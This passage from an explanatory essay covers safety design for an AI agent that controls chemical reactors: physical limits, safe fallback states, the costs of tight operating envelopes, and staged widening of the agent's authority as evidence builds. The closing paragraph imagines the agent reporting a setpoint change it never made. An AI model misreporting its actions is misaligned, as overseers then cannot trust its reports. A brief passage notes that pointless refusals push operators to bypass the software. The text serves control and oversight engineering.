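No list of limits is complete, but engineers can check a one-line rule about spare cooling much more easily than they can check the agent. It also helps if the people checking the rule did not configure the agent, since they are less likely to repeat the assumptions built into it. The 61508 Association recommends separate teams, documents and tests for control and safety for much the same reason.

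Physical limits have fewer gaps than written ones and depend less on anyone's foresight. A feed pump that cannot deliver more than 80 litres a minute limits the heat to 972 kW at 84 °C, whatever the agent requests. That is below the 1,180 kW that the jacket can remove with water at 25 °C. IEC advises companies to consider redesigning the process in this way if the analysis calls for a safety function at the highest level. The limit still rests on assumptions about the process. Somebody had to choose the size of the pump, and a more reactive recipe could make it too large.

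### When stopping is dangerous

Switching off only the AI agent in a plant can leave the reactor at a dangerous setpoint. The result of a shutdown depends on what gets switched off and what state the equipment is in at the time, so being able to switch off an AI system does not guarantee safety, though people often assume it does.

Stopping everything in a chemical reactor can make things worse. If the stirrer stops while the feed continues, unreacted material collects in the tank and may react all at once when the stirrer restarts. If the cooling pump stops along with the agent, the mixture heats up. Designers therefore need to define a safe state for each kind of failure.

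| What goes wrong | A poor response | A safer response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops answering | Keep its last setpoints | Return to the fixed recipe under the PID controllers |
| The cooling weakens | Shut off all power | Close the feed and open the emergency cooling |
| The stirrer stops | Restart it at once | Close the feed, keep cooling and check for unreacted material |
| Several reactors need to vent together | Let each follow its own rule | Coordinate them so that the shared flare can cope |

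The last row matters most for a company that runs the same agent on several reactors. IEC requires designers to identify states that are safe individually but create a new hazard together, such as several units releasing gas to one flare at the same time. Virginia's data centres and Waymo's cars caused problems in the same way.

The objection therefore rules out a single off switch for every kind of trouble. Fallbacks can still work, but they are more expensive because engineers have to design and test one for each kind. Engineers also need to keep false alarms rare. IEC requires a maximum rate of unnecessary trips because each one makes the plant shut down and restart.

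### What tight limits cost

A company buys an agent to find better operating points, but narrow limits may rule out the best ones. In the chocolate warehouse, the best setpoint is 19 °C, which saves €3.20 an hour compared with 15 °C. With a cautious limit of 18 °C, the company still saves €2.40 an hour, three quarters as much.

Moving from 18 to 19 °C saves another €0.80 an hour, but if the chocolate starts to spoil at 18 °C, the same move costs €30 an hour in spoilage. Allowing 19 °C is therefore worthwhile only if the company puts the chance of this below about 2.7 per cent (0.80 ÷ 30). Above that, the 18 °C limit is more profitable as well as safer.

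Limits that change with conditions recover some of the loss. A fixed rule that is safe in July would forbid 84 °C with the full feed all year. The rule on spare cooling allows it when the water is cold. That rule also depends on one more sensor, so the software should return to the July limits whenever that sensor's readings look doubtful.

The objection still has some force where a plant already runs close to its limits and the remaining gains lie near the edge. Operators who meet too many pointless refusals may also look for a way around the software. IEC requires designers of safety functions to specify how people may override them and how the override ends, and it makes sense to specify the same for an envelope.

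### Widening authority in stages

Companies can start with tight limits and relax them as evidence accumulates. CISA and its partners similarly recommend testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and only after that in the plant itself. The thresholds below are illustrative and apply to the resin reactor.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to go further |
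|---|---|---|
| Replay | Read records of past batches and make proposals that nobody carries out | Sound proposals for past upsets, including hot days and faulty sensors |
| Advise only | Recommend setpoints to the operator | 3,000 proposals in a row without a harmful one, in every season |
| Act after human approval | Change a setpoint once the operator agrees | A measured catch rate for planted errors, limits that refuse every forbidden command in tests, and successful drills with the fallback |
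| Act alone within narrow limits | Choose 79 to 81 °C and 65 to 75 litres a minute | A year without a trip caused by the agent, and reports that match the command log |
| Act alone within wider limits | Choose 76 to 84 °C and 60 to 100 litres a minute, with 100 kW of spare cooling | The same evidence, renewed each year |

If none of n proposals is harmful, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of harmful proposals is below 3/n. An agent that makes 60 changes a day would reach 3,000 proposals in 50 days, which would put the upper limit at one in 1,000. But at that rate, the agent would make about 22 harmful changes a year, far more than the one a year in the earlier calculation. If no human checked the changes and the trip failed once in a hundred demands, the company could expect an accident about every four and a half years.

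The company would need about three years without a harmful change to show from the record alone that the agent makes no more than one a year. Few companies will wait that long, and the model will probably have changed by then, so the company also has to rely on the narrow limits. Between 79 and 81 °C with a moderate feed, most wrong setpoints waste a little money and cannot overheat the tank, so the agent's error rate matters much less.

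Fifty days in spring also don't show how the agent will perform in July, so the company should count the conditions the agent has faced as well as its proposals. It can create some of the rarer conditions by planting faulty readings.

A new version of the model is in effect a new agent, so it should go back to the replay stage, though it may then advance faster. Keeping the trip separate from the agent makes such updates easier. The 61508 Association notes that control systems change far more often than safety systems, and separation lets engineers change one without revalidating the other.

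The agent's authority also has to shrink when there is evidence that it is unreliable. If it causes a trip or reports a change it never made, it should drop back at least one stage until somebody has found the cause. The company can do this only if its operators have kept practicing manual operation.
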